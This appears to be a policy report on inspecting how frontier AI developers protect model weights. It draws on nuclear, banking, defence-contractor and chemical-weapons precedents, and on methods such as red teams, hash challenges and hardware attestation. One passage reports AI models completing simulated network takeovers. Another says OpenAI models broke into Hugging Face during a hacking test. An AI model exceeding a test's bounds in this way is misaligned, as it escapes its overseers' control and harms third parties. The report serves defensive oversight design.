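GAO has also tested the approval process itself, by sending the regulators of radioactive material applications from companies that didn't exist.

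GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes the first test, in which investigators invented a company and got a genuine licence for it from the NRC. They had to leave their Washington office only to collect and send mail. They then altered the licence so that it appeared to permit unlimited purchases. They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when it said it would visit the company before deciding.

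GAO made the test harder for itself in 2016 by inventing three companies and renting an empty space for each (*Nuclear Security*, 2016). Regulators turned down two of the licence applications but approved the third. GAO altered that licence too, and two suppliers agreed to sell it quantities of material that together fell into a more dangerous category. White (2016), replying for the NRC, emphasised that only one of the three attempts had succeeded.

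The investigators had done nothing to make the rented spaces look like working businesses. Exchange Monitor reports that the official who approved the third application accepted assurances that the company would hire staff and build its facilities and secure storage after it had the licence. A site visit helps only if the official insists on seeing the security measures before approving them.

In the third test, GAO used counterfeit licences instead of applying for real ones. From 2020, it set up five shell companies, according to *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials*, a notice from New Jersey's environmental regulator (NJDEP). The companies had no premises. Two suppliers accepted their orders, but a third order failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake, the NRC says. GAO refused the shipments on delivery so that the material went back to the sellers.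 It then recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify licences for this category of material.

By then, the NRC's commissioners had told their staff to draft a rule to prevent a repeat of the first two tests. Under the NRC plan, an unknown applicant would need its safety and security equipment in place before it got a licence.

Leading AI developers are well known, so a regulator is less likely to license a fictitious one than to approve a real one's security plan when half of the measures are still promises, as the official did in 2016. Invented companies are a greater danger in the chip trade, where a front company may lease a building and claim to run a data centre. The Commerce Department could copy GAO by setting up a false buyer and seeing which exporters ask who its customers are. The 2022 test also suggests that a cloud company should check with the authority that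 a developer's approval is genuine and current before accepting the weights.

### Threat-led tests of banks

The nearest precedent for AI comes from European banking. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires "threat-led penetration testing" of financial institutions that the authorities select. Testers study who is likely to attack the institution and imitate those attackers. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains in its publication *DORA* that they test the institution's critical live systems while customers and staff are using them.

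Each selected institution must go through a test at least every three years. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* puts the active phase at 12 weeks or more, much longer than a nuclear exercise. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26* notes that the staff who defend the systems don't know about the test. A few people at the institution do have to know, so that they can stop it if something goes wrong. The test therefore shows how the defenders work on ordinary days, which the NRC's exercises can't do.

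The red team has four weeks after the active phase to write its report. Attackers and defenders then review the test together to identify what the defenders missed. The institution sends a summary of the findings to the authority, which issues an attestation that the test took place. Authorities in other EU countries can accept the attestation instead of ordering their own test.

The largest banks must use outside testers. Other institutions can use their own staff but must bring in outsiders for every third test. The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) sets detailed standards for internal testers and for each phase of the test.

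DORA's first cycle runs until January 2028, so it is too early to say whether the tests reduce successful attacks. But they show that a regulator can require long, secret tests of systems that a company must keep running.

### Government red teams at AI developers

Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration testing in SAFE-AI, their proposed licensing regime. They also suggest a voluntary version in which the government would give AI developers more access to its testers. Government teams make the most sense at the higher security levels, where the attacker is a foreign intelligence agency whose methods a private firm may not know.

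The regulator would first have to decide what access the red team starts with. A team that starts outside the network may try for three months without getting in, and reveal nothing about what a dishonest engineer could do. Other tests should therefore start with the access of an ordinary employee, a cloud technician, or one of the developer's own AI agents.

The exercise also needs a defined target. For encrypted weights, the equivalent of a nuclear plant's target set is the file and the key together, so a red team that gets only the file has only partly succeeded. The regulator should record when the defenders noticed the attack. If an egress limit makes copying the weights take ten days, a team that goes unnoticed for two days has achieved much less than one that goes unnoticed for two weeks.

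Assumptions about the attacker will need frequent updates because AI is making attackers more capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range represents a corporate network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Given the same amount of computation, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed nearly ten. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

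The range had no human defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that an AI model could steal from a well-defended developer. But they suggest that criminals with such a model could attempt attacks that used to need a skilled team. RAND's classes of attacker date from 2024, before any model could do this. If a regulator updated its description of the assumed attacker only every three years, as often as banks must be tested under DORA, the description would be badly out of date by the end of each cycle.

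A review every six months seems more reasonable, with an extra one when a new model does much better on the ranges. As GAO advised the NRC, the regulator should write down in advance what would make it change its description of the attacker. Otherwise, companies will argue that each stronger attacker is too expensive to defend against. The red team should be able to use the developer's newest model, since an intruder or a misbehaving agent inside the company might have it before anyone outside does.

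### The risk of testing live systems

Testing a copy of the network is safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten account or unlisted connection that a thief would use. Testing the live network can find these, but it can also interrupt customers' service, expose their data or leave an opening for a real thief.

As in an ordinary inspection, the target should be a dummy file. It should be the same size as the weights and be stored and protected in the same way. Someone who isn't defending the network should be able to stop the test at any time, and the red team should record everything it does so that the company can undo it. The defenders must treat every alarm as real, because a thief could otherwise pass for the red team.

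AI agents could make long tests much cheaper, but using them is risky. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a hacking test. A regulator that used agents on a live network would need technical limits on what they could reach and a person watching them.

### What a pass or a failure proves

If the red team reaches the dummy file, the company had at least one weakness on that day which a similar attacker could have used. This is strong evidence provided the report describes what help the team had, because a team that started with an engineer's account has not shown that an outsider could reach the file.

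Passing a simulated attack is much weaker evidence than failing one. A site that would fail one test in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test and, if the tests are independent, an 81% chance of passing two. A site would have to pass 29 in a row before a regulator could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in ten. With one test every three years, that would take more than 80 years.

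The NRC can learn more by combining results from all its plants, since 30 effective exercises out of 33 give a rough idea of the industry's overall performance. With only a dozen large AI developers, a regulator would have far fewer results to combine. It would also have to consider every site that holds the same weights. If ten sites each had an independent 10% chance of losing to a particular attacker, the attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at at least one.

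Even when a company passes, a regulator should ask how far the red team got and what stopped it. If the team got past every control except the last, a thief who could also beat that one would have gotten the weights.

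## Who inspects and what they may see

How far a regulator can trust a report on a company's security depends on who wrote it and what the company let them see. The regulator could accept the company's signed statement, rely on the company's internal auditors, make the company hire a private firm, send officials to inspect, or station an official at the site.

| Arrangement | Who pays the checker | Usual access | Main weakness |
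|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company | Everything | The company may be mistaken or lying |
| Internal audit | The company | Nearly everything | Managers can cut the budget or ignore the result |
| Private auditor | Usually the company | What the contract allows | A strict auditor may lose the client |
| Government inspector | The state | What the law allows, during visits | Too few staff, and sometimes ties to the site |
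| Inspector based on site | The state | About as much as an employee, all year | May grow too close to the staff |

### Evidence on self-attestation

US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements from NIST. According to Mitch and colleagues, the Defense Department at first took contractors' word that they complied. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit, and the DoD Office of Inspector General reported the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

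The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 for reasons such as an expired contract and added one from an earlier audit, which left ten. Seven of these did not enforce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Six were slow to fix known weaknesses in their networks, and three gave staff access they did not need for their duties. The department had no process for checking any of this and did not always know which contractors held the information.

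The sample was small and not statistical, so it can't give a failure rate for all 12,075 contractors. The companies' explanations are more informative. One company thought its building was secure enough that it didn't need multifactor authentication, and an administrator at another said the cost was a hardship for small businesses. Both companies could have signed an attestation in good faith if they had misread the requirement. In 2025, two of the audit's recommendations were still open.

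The US health department relied mainly on self-assessment in its early years of enforcing the security rules for patient records, according to Mitch and colleagues. It later audited organisations chosen partly at random. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) found that, of the 63 healthcare providers, insurers and similar bodies audited on security, only nine had adequately analysed the risks to their data and only four were managing those risks adequately.

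These were desk audits, in which officials read documents that the organisations sent in. A hospital with good security would have done badly if its records were poor, and a hospital might have done well by sending a well-written manual that nobody followed. Some of the documents, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage, had nothing to do with security. Of the 56 organisations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request.

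Both audits show that self-attestation left large gaps, but neither compared self-attesting organisations with similar ones under outside assessment, so they don't show how many of the gaps an outside assessor would have closed. A leading AI developer also has far more security expertise than a small clinic, and would probably not forget multifactor authentication. It could more easily misjudge newer controls, for example by wrongly concluding that its approved programs can't leak weights when an engineer combines them.

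### The move to outside assessment in defence

After the 2019 audit, the Defense Department decided that many contractors would need an outside assessment to win contracts, under a programme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The programme began in November 2025 with self-assessments, and the requirement for outside assessments was due to start a year later.

The department suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's complaint of "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones. The Small Business Administration put the cost for some companies at nearly $600,000. The department promised a review within 60 days and kept the self-assessments and some assessments by government staff, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends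 CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The suspension was still in place on 31 August, when SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) appeared.

There were also too few assessors. Smith (2026) reported in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* that about 80,000 contractors needed the middle level of certification, but only 92 organisations could assess them in December 2025. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were 103 by May. If all 80,000 contractors needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about five a week. An industry executive told Host that only about 1% of the companies that needed this certification had it.

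The department objected to the cost, so the suspension is little evidence of whether outside assessment improves security. Cost is a much weaker objection for frontier AI. Even $600,000 is only 0.3% of the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra, and a regulator would need to cover about a dozen large developers.

### Internal auditors

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work is under review. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to staff the role: employees only, an outside firm, or an employee in charge of outside specialists. They see the third as the most flexible, because the company can limit the most sensitive information to its own staff and still get an outside opinion on the rest.

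Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders and can return the next day if something looks odd. Gomez and colleagues say these auditors could check the protection of weights, access controls and logging, among other things, but found little evidence that anyone currently provides this kind of assurance across a whole AI company. Outside testers mostly examine particular models, and the usual security certificates cover only separate technical claims.

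The main weakness of internal audit is its limited independence. An auditor who reports to the board has some protection from an angry head of engineering, but less from a founder who dominates the board. A regulator should therefore treat internal audit as evidence, not as a substitute for inspection. It could require the company to keep every internal audit report on weight security and show it to inspectors. If the internal auditor recorded an unlisted copy of the weights in March and the copy was still there in June, the inspector would have evidence that management was slow to act on audit findings.

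### The Gujarat experiment

Private auditors are more independent than employees, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who reports too many problems. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year randomised trial at factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

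Gujarat already required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The researchers took 473 plants and left about half of them under this system. For the other half, they changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for real measurements.
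- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit (a back-check).
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers, not just measuring badly.

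Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work in both groups, which means the firms already knew how to measure pollution and reported it honestly once they had a reason to.

The plants also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. These had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Honest auditing would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on the reports.

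The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or central payment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than security. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney, but an auditor's judgement that staff understand a procedure is hard to repeat. But many custody checks have a definite answer. A second team could retest whether a former employee's password still works, or recount the accounts that can release a key.

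Illinois will let each developer choose its own auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment. The state could instead charge developers a fee, assign auditors at random and repeat some of the auditors' tests. Random assignment would achieve less if only two or three firms were qualified, because each would soon audit the same developer again. The state should also bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, because the prospect of a consulting contract could influence an auditor as much as the audit fee could.

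### RAND's two voluntary models

Mitch and colleagues outline two schemes that rely on private assessors. The first, SecureAI, would cover developers that want federal agencies to use their models. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services.

An official would first decide how much harm a compromised model could do, given the data it would handle. The developer would choose an accredited assessor to test its security, and would submit a security plan. If the result was good enough, the programme office would authorise federal use for a set period, such as two years. The developer would have to scan its networks regularly, report incidents and be reassessed after major changes to the model.

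The required security would rise with the sensitivity of the data, from roughly SL1–SL3 for personnel records to SL5 for secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The scheme would also leave out developers that don't want government business. Because the developer picks the assessor, SecureAI has the same conflict of interest as the old system in Gujarat. The programme office could remove this conflict by assigning assessors from the accredited list.

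In the second scheme, an industry consortium would set the standards and certify its members. A developer would register its model, assess itself and then undergo an outside audit. One committee would review the result and list certified models in a public register. Another would accredit the auditors, and a neutral panel would settle disputes. The government's representatives would have no vote.

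Mitch and colleagues expect this scheme to have the weakest incentives to join and probably the most lenient standards, though its members would know the technology best. Developers would also sit on the body that judges their competitors, so they might go easy on each other or learn details of a rival's security that they don't need to know.

Accreditation doesn't guarantee competence. The payment card industry requires companies that handle card data to pass scans by approved tools. Mitch and colleagues cite research that found some of these tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. An AI regulator could test its assessors in the same way, by having a developer plant a harmless flaw and seeing which assessors report it.

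### Government inspectors and their parent agencies

Officials aren't paid by the company they inspect, but their employer may have an interest in the result. For example, the Federal Select Agent Program inspects US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Its inspectors work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department, which both run laboratories that the programme inspects.

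In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), GAO found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The programme had taken steps to reduce the conflict, such as having one department's inspectors lead visits to the other's laboratories, but mostly after someone raised a concern. It had not regularly assessed the risks in its own structure, and GAO recommended that it do so. The two organisations agreed and have since put more of their joint planning in writing, but their inspectors still work for departments that own some of the laboratories.

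GAO also found that the programme had not formally identified the most dangerous activities, so its inspections might not focus on them. Laboratory staff and experts complained that inspectors spent too long on matters such as inventories. A thief can grow more of a pathogen from a tiny sample, so a complete set of vials is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. The same is true of a complete set of weight files, since a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

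An AI inspectorate would have similar conflicts. SAFE-AI would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have good technical staff, but they also use AI models, and an agency that relies on a developer may not want a finding that interrupts its supply. Swapping inspectors between departments, as the pathogen programme does, would not help much if both departments bought from the same developer.

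A separate agency with its own budget would be more independent, but it would take longer to build and would have to borrow experts at first. Congress could instead put the inspectors in an existing department and give their head a fixed term and the right to publish findings without the secretary's approval. In that case, any government laboratory that holds restricted weights should be inspected by a department other than its own.

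### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

In addition to making visits, the NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They work there every day, attend meetings, walk through the plant and read the records of equipment faults.

Federal rules require a nuclear plant's operator to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors a rent-free office and the same unfettered access as regular employees, once the inspectors have met the plant's identification and safety requirements. Staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived or warn colleagues that one is coming. The residents report to an NRC regional office, which also decides when they leave. The NRC limits an inspector's time at one plant, normally to seven years, to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

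In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies would then have outsiders present between formal reviews, which no US law requires of them.

Embedded evaluators resemble resident inspectors only in limited ways. Federal rules give NRC residents their access, while embedded evaluators depend on an agreement with the company. That agreement might cover the systems that store the weights, but evaluators usually test how models behave, which does not require seeing key logs. Residents report to the agency that can order a plant to shut down, whereas embedded evaluators report to their own employer and can tell the government or the public only what the agreement permits.

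Probably the most important difference is that a company can remove evaluators it has invited in, by ending the arrangement or not renewing it, while a nuclear operator can complain about a resident inspector but can't dismiss one. Removing evaluators would bring the company bad publicity, especially if they could explain why they left. If a confidentiality clause covered their departure, a threat to leave would be almost completely ineffective.

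A law could bring these pledges closer to the NRC's system by setting the minimum access, letting evaluators contact the regulator directly and requiring the regulator's consent before a company removes an evaluator. Even then, on-site inspectors may still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant.

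One resident inspector couldn't watch ten data centres. Residents would probably be best placed in the office where staff approve weight transfers and manage keys, while visiting inspectors check the buildings.

### Whether enough inspectors exist

Stationing two resident inspectors at each of 12 developers would add 24 people to the roughly 43 inspectors needed for quarterly visits. Both numbers are small by the standards of most inspectorates, but few people know how to examine AI chips, large cloud networks and the methods of foreign intelligence agencies.

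Much of the work needs less specialised skill. Gomez and colleagues judge that ordinary experience in auditing computer security transfers well to checking controls such as logging and access, and that these checks rely less on AI experts than tests of a model do. An inspectorate could therefore send one chip specialist with several general security inspectors. It could probably recruit enough people for sites at SL3 if it paid well.

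SL4 and SL5 are harder to inspect, because inspectors need to know how state-backed attackers work. Much of that information is classified, so inspectors need security clearances, which can take many months to get. Mitch and colleagues suggest using testers from the National Security Agency and CISA, who already help defence contractors for free. Those teams have other work, though, and nobody has published a count of the cleared people who could inspect an AI data centre. Mitch and colleagues also warn that the government may lack the expertise to keep its requirements up to date.

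Regulators elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff. The office that enforces the health-data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60, while complaints and incidents rose. An AI inspectorate could ban its staff from joining an inspected company for a year or two after they leave. This would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but would make the job less attractive to people whom AI companies want to hire.

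### Inspectors as a route for theft

Anyone who inspects how model weights are protected also learns something about how to steal them. A security plan shows where the weights are, who can reach them and which measures are unfinished. A regulator that held the plans of a dozen developers would be a better target for a spy than most of those developers.

Something similar has already happened to CISA, a US security regulator. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into the online system where it kept records on high-risk chemical plants. The intruder used a weakness in a remote-access product made by Ivanti and installed a program that allowed repeated access. A few days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect their Ivanti products.

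The system held declarations of chemicals, vulnerability assessments, site security plans and the personal details that plants had submitted for terrorism checks on staff. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any of it, and said that the data was encrypted and that the intruder could not reach the keys. But it could not rule out unauthorised access, and in June it advised the plants to tell the people affected. CISA could not notify many of them directly because it had never collected their contact details.

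The programme's legal authority had lapsed six months before the break-in. CISA could no longer inspect the plants, but it still held the plans that showed how to attack them. An AI inspection law should specify what happens to such records if the programme ends.

The law should also keep the regulator from holding most of the records. Inspectors could read the security plan at the developer's site, on the developer's computer, and take away only their findings and hashes of the documents they relied on, which could be used to detect later changes. This would slow down reviews and make it harder to compare companies. Those drawbacks would outweigh the benefit for ordinary business records, but probably not for a security plan, which a thief could use to decide where to start.

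Inspectors need the same vetting as employees with similar access. They should not bring their own laptops or drives into a server room or have accounts on the systems that hold the weights. A company employee can enter the commands while the inspector watches, which also protects the inspector from blame if something later goes missing.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Diplomats dealt with the conflict between inspection and secrecy when they wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. A member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of almost any site, including a military base or a private factory. Managed access lets the host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors look for evidence on the specific suspicion. The procedure has several steps:

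1. The state making the request names the site and explains its concern. The Convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority of its members.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours after they arrive.
3. The inspectors and the host negotiate the boundary of the area to inspect. If they can't agree, the host's proposal eventually applies, within limits that the treaty sets.
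4. The host briefs the inspectors, who propose a plan for the visit. The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host must let them inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether certain substances are present, or ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random.
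6. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way.
7. The inspectors report the facts they found and how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation has occurred.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has been tested in exercises but not in a real dispute. Its main idea still suits AI well. An inspector checking whether two people approved a transfer of weights needs to see the approval record and the identities behind it, but not the name of the research project. The developer could cover everything else on the screen. If it also wanted to hide the approvers' names, it could let the inspector speak to both people under code names and check that their badges opened the right doors.

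Random selection is especially useful when a developer does not want inspectors to see every server. The developer could let them choose 50 of 12,500 and prepare only those. It must not know the choice in advance or be able to exclude a server once inspectors have picked it. If the developer objects to one, the inspector should record the refusal and pick others from the same room.

The timetable would have to change, because a company could delete every unauthorised copy of its weights in far less than 108 hours. The duty to preserve logs would have to apply before any discussion of what the company may hide. The approval could also settle most of these questions beforehand by listing what the company may hide and what evidence it must offer instead.

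### Proving custody without seeing the weights

Inspectors need to know where the weights are and what can access them, but they almost never need to read the weights themselves. A machine can often check location and access without revealing the contents.

An inspector can match a file to the register by its hash, but a company could repeat the registered hash without having the file at hand. To prevent this, the inspector could supply a random number for the company to combine with the weights before hashing them. The inspector has no copy of the weights to check the result against, so the two sides would prepare a set of random numbers and their correct hashes under supervision when they register the model. The inspector would keep the correct hashes and use one number at each visit. At 1 GB a second, hashing a 1 TB model takes about 17 minutes.

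A correct answer to the random-number challenge proves that the company still has the file. To confirm that the file is the model that evaluators tested, someone must have watched the company load it and compared its outputs with the test results. To confirm where the file is, the inspector would have to watch an isolated machine do the calculation, since an employee could otherwise send the random number to another data centre and return the answer.

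Hardware attestation is a chip's signed report on its software, which gives inspectors evidence about the machine running the model. The chip records hashes of its software as it starts and signs them together with a random number from the inspector, so that the company can't replay an old report. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If the key management system releases the weights' decryption key only after the same check, a machine with unapproved software can't decrypt the weights.

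The designers of attestation mainly wanted to protect customers from software on a machine they had rented. Attestation is weaker in an inspection, where the possible cheat owns the machine and keeps it in a private building all year. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University tapped the memory connections of a server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge attestation reports. The inspector should therefore combine attestation with seals on the servers, visits to a random sample and, where possible, chips whose keys are harder to extract.

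| Claim | Evidence without seeing the weights | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The company still has the registered file | Fresh hash with the inspector's random number | That no other copy exists |
| The chip started with approved software | Signed report from the chip | That the software has no flaw and nobody has extracted the key |
| Only approved machines can decrypt the weights | Key releases matched with chip reports | That nobody copied the key earlier or decrypted the weights elsewhere |
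| Nobody can export weights alone | Failed attempt to export a dummy file | That two employees won't conspire |
| Outgoing data stayed under the limit | Meter readings matched with the carrier's figures | That nobody carried out a drive or used a hidden connection |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | Consistent logs and no unexplained alarms | The claim itself |

No inspector can certify the last claim, that the weights have never been stolen, though it is the one the public cares about most. If the logs are complete, the keys never left approved hardware, and the outgoing data was too small to contain a useful copy, then theft over the network is unlikely to have happened during the period the records cover. But the records don't cover earlier periods, so a developer that adopts these controls a year after training a model can't use them to show that nobody copied the weights during that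 year.

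## What follows a failed inspection

Regulators usually respond to a failed inspection in steps. The inspector records a finding, the holder writes a plan to correct the problem by a deadline, and an inspector returns to check whether it worked. If it didn't, the regulator can fine the holder, suspend some of its operations and finally revoke its approval. Mitch and colleagues found that US security programmes rarely used the later steps. Most seemed to punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations, because their main aim was to get weaknesses fixed.

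### How the NRC grades findings

The NRC has graded most reactor findings by colour since 2000. For many safety findings, the colour depends on how much the failure raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Power Magazine lists the meaning of each colour.

| Colour | Significance | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
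| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A finding of any colour except Green leads to extra inspection. Every quarter, the NRC also uses its findings, along with performance figures from the plant's owner, to place each reactor in one of five columns. As the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear explains in *Reactor Performance* (2024), a reactor in Column 1 gets only ordinary inspections. The NRC's regional office pays more attention to reactors in Columns 2 and 3, and its headquarters gets involved with those in Columns 4 and 5. The NRC doesn't allow a plant in Column 5 to operate. A company can therefore predict fairly well what a finding will lead to.

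Security findings are harder to grade, because nobody can calculate the yearly chance that terrorists will attack. The NRC uses a separate procedure for them and keeps the analysis secret. In its public letters, it normally discloses only that a plant has at least one security finding above Green. The NRC says it withholds the number and colours to avoid helping an attacker.

An AI regulator could grade each inspection finding by which other safeguards still protected the weights, since it couldn't calculate the chance of a theft. A missing signature on an approval form would be minor if the system had still required two people to authorize access. A former employee's account that could release a decryption key by itself would be critical.

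### Inattentive guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007, a former manager at Wackenhut, the firm that guarded the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards were sleeping on duty. He wrote that they woke for radio checks and went back to sleep, and he suggested putting cameras in the areas where they waited. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later found that NRC staff had left out the camera suggestion when they passed the warning to the plant's owner, Exelon. The staff closed the case in August as unsubstantiated.

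On 10 September, a New York television station told the NRC that it had video of the guards. It showed ten of them appearing inattentive on four dates between March and August. They were in a locked "ready room", where guards wait to respond to an attack, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. The table shows what happened next.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2007 | The NRC tells Exelon and increases its own oversight |
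| 19 to 21 September | Managers start supervising the guards around the clock, and the NRC sends a special inspection team |
| 19 October | The NRC sends a letter that records the temporary measures and the schedule for permanent ones |
| 21 December | The NRC gives the finding a preliminary grade above Green |
| February 2008 | The NRC makes the final grade White |
| 25 July 2008 | Inspectors finish checking the corrections |
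| 6 January 2009 | The NRC proposes a $65,000 fine |

The NRC (2007) gave Exelon 30 days to dispute the preliminary grade in writing or ask for a meeting. It published the final colour because so much about the case was already public (NRC, *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action*, 2008). The inspectors had concluded that the plant's security was not significantly degraded, which helps explain a grade that may seem mild. In its report to the Senate, the NRC (2008) noted that the guards in the ready room had no surveillance duties and each carried two communication devices.

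The NRC fined Exelon after investigators found that guards had been deliberately inattentive and deliberately failed to report each other, according to the agency's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. The watchdog group POGO complained in *With Small Fine, NRC Doesn't Rise To Hold EXELON Accountable* that the $65,000 fine probably didn't even cover the cost of the NRC's investigation. Exelon also replaced Wackenhut's guards with its own, which was probably a stronger warning to other security contractors than the fine.

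The best feature of the NRC's response was that supervision improved first, within about ten days of the station's call. The grade took five months and the fine almost sixteen. An AI regulator should also insist on temporary protection before it argues with the company about how serious the failure was.

The NRC has since decided to record fewer minor findings. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) predicts fewer documented findings of very low safety significance, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the overall cut in routine inspection hours as 38%. The changes free inspectors to focus on more serious problems, but minor findings can reveal a decline early. At Peach Bottom, inspectors who reviewed the plant's own past records found several missed opportunities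 that pointed to a worsening security force.

### Gun dealers and enforcement policy

Congress lets ATF revoke a gun dealer's licence for a wilful violation but doesn't require it to, so the number of revocations depends heavily on the administration's policy.

In June 2021, the Biden administration announced "zero tolerance" for dealers who wilfully broke the law. A single wilful violation from a short list would normally cost a dealer its licence. AmmoLand's *Trump Administration Formally Ends Biden-Era War on Gun Dealers* (2025) gives the list:

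- transferring a gun to someone who may not own one
- skipping a required background check
- falsifying records
- failing to respond to a request to trace a gun
- refusing an inspection.

Revocations rose from 27 in fiscal year 2021 to 90 the next year. Just Security reports that they reached 195 in 2024, when about 2% of inspections led to revocation, the highest rate in nearly 20 years. Even under zero tolerance, the great majority of inspected dealers kept their licences.

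The trade magazine Shooting Industry complained in *Good Riddance, Zero Tolerance* that dealers had lost their licences over paperwork errors, or given them up under threat of prosecution. ATF softened its zero-tolerance policy in August 2024, but The Trace (2025) reports that the change became public only the following January, through a lawsuit. The Trump administration repealed the policy in April 2025 (Reuters, *US Justice Department repeals Biden-era 'zero tolerance' policy for gun dealers*).

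ATF inspectors now weigh all the circumstances. The Smoking Gun's *ATF Reverses Course* quotes the new policy, under which inadvertent errors on forms are not wilful unless the dealer was at least "plainly indifferent" to its legal duties. Dealers who lost their licences may also reapply. The same violation could have ended a business in 2023 and led to a warning in 2025, even though Congress didn't change the grounds for revocation.

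To limit such swings, an AI law could set a minimum consequence for a few clear violations, such as refusing entry, falsifying a log or hiding a copy of the weights, and leave everything else to the regulator's discretion. The minimum should probably be a suspension of new releases rather than revocation. ATF can close one gun shop with little effect on the supply of guns, but a government that relies on a developer's models would hesitate to shut that developer down, and the developer would know it.

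### RAND's penalties for AI developers

Under the SAFE-AI proposal by Mitch and colleagues, a developer that failed an inspection would first get a corrective plan. It might have 90 days to fix moderate problems and 30 days for critical ones, with monthly video calls to review progress. A developer that finished on time would face no penalty. Otherwise, the regulator could impose fines, for which the proposal gives illustrative amounts:

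| Violation | Examples | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures, wilful negligence, compromised sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until fixed |

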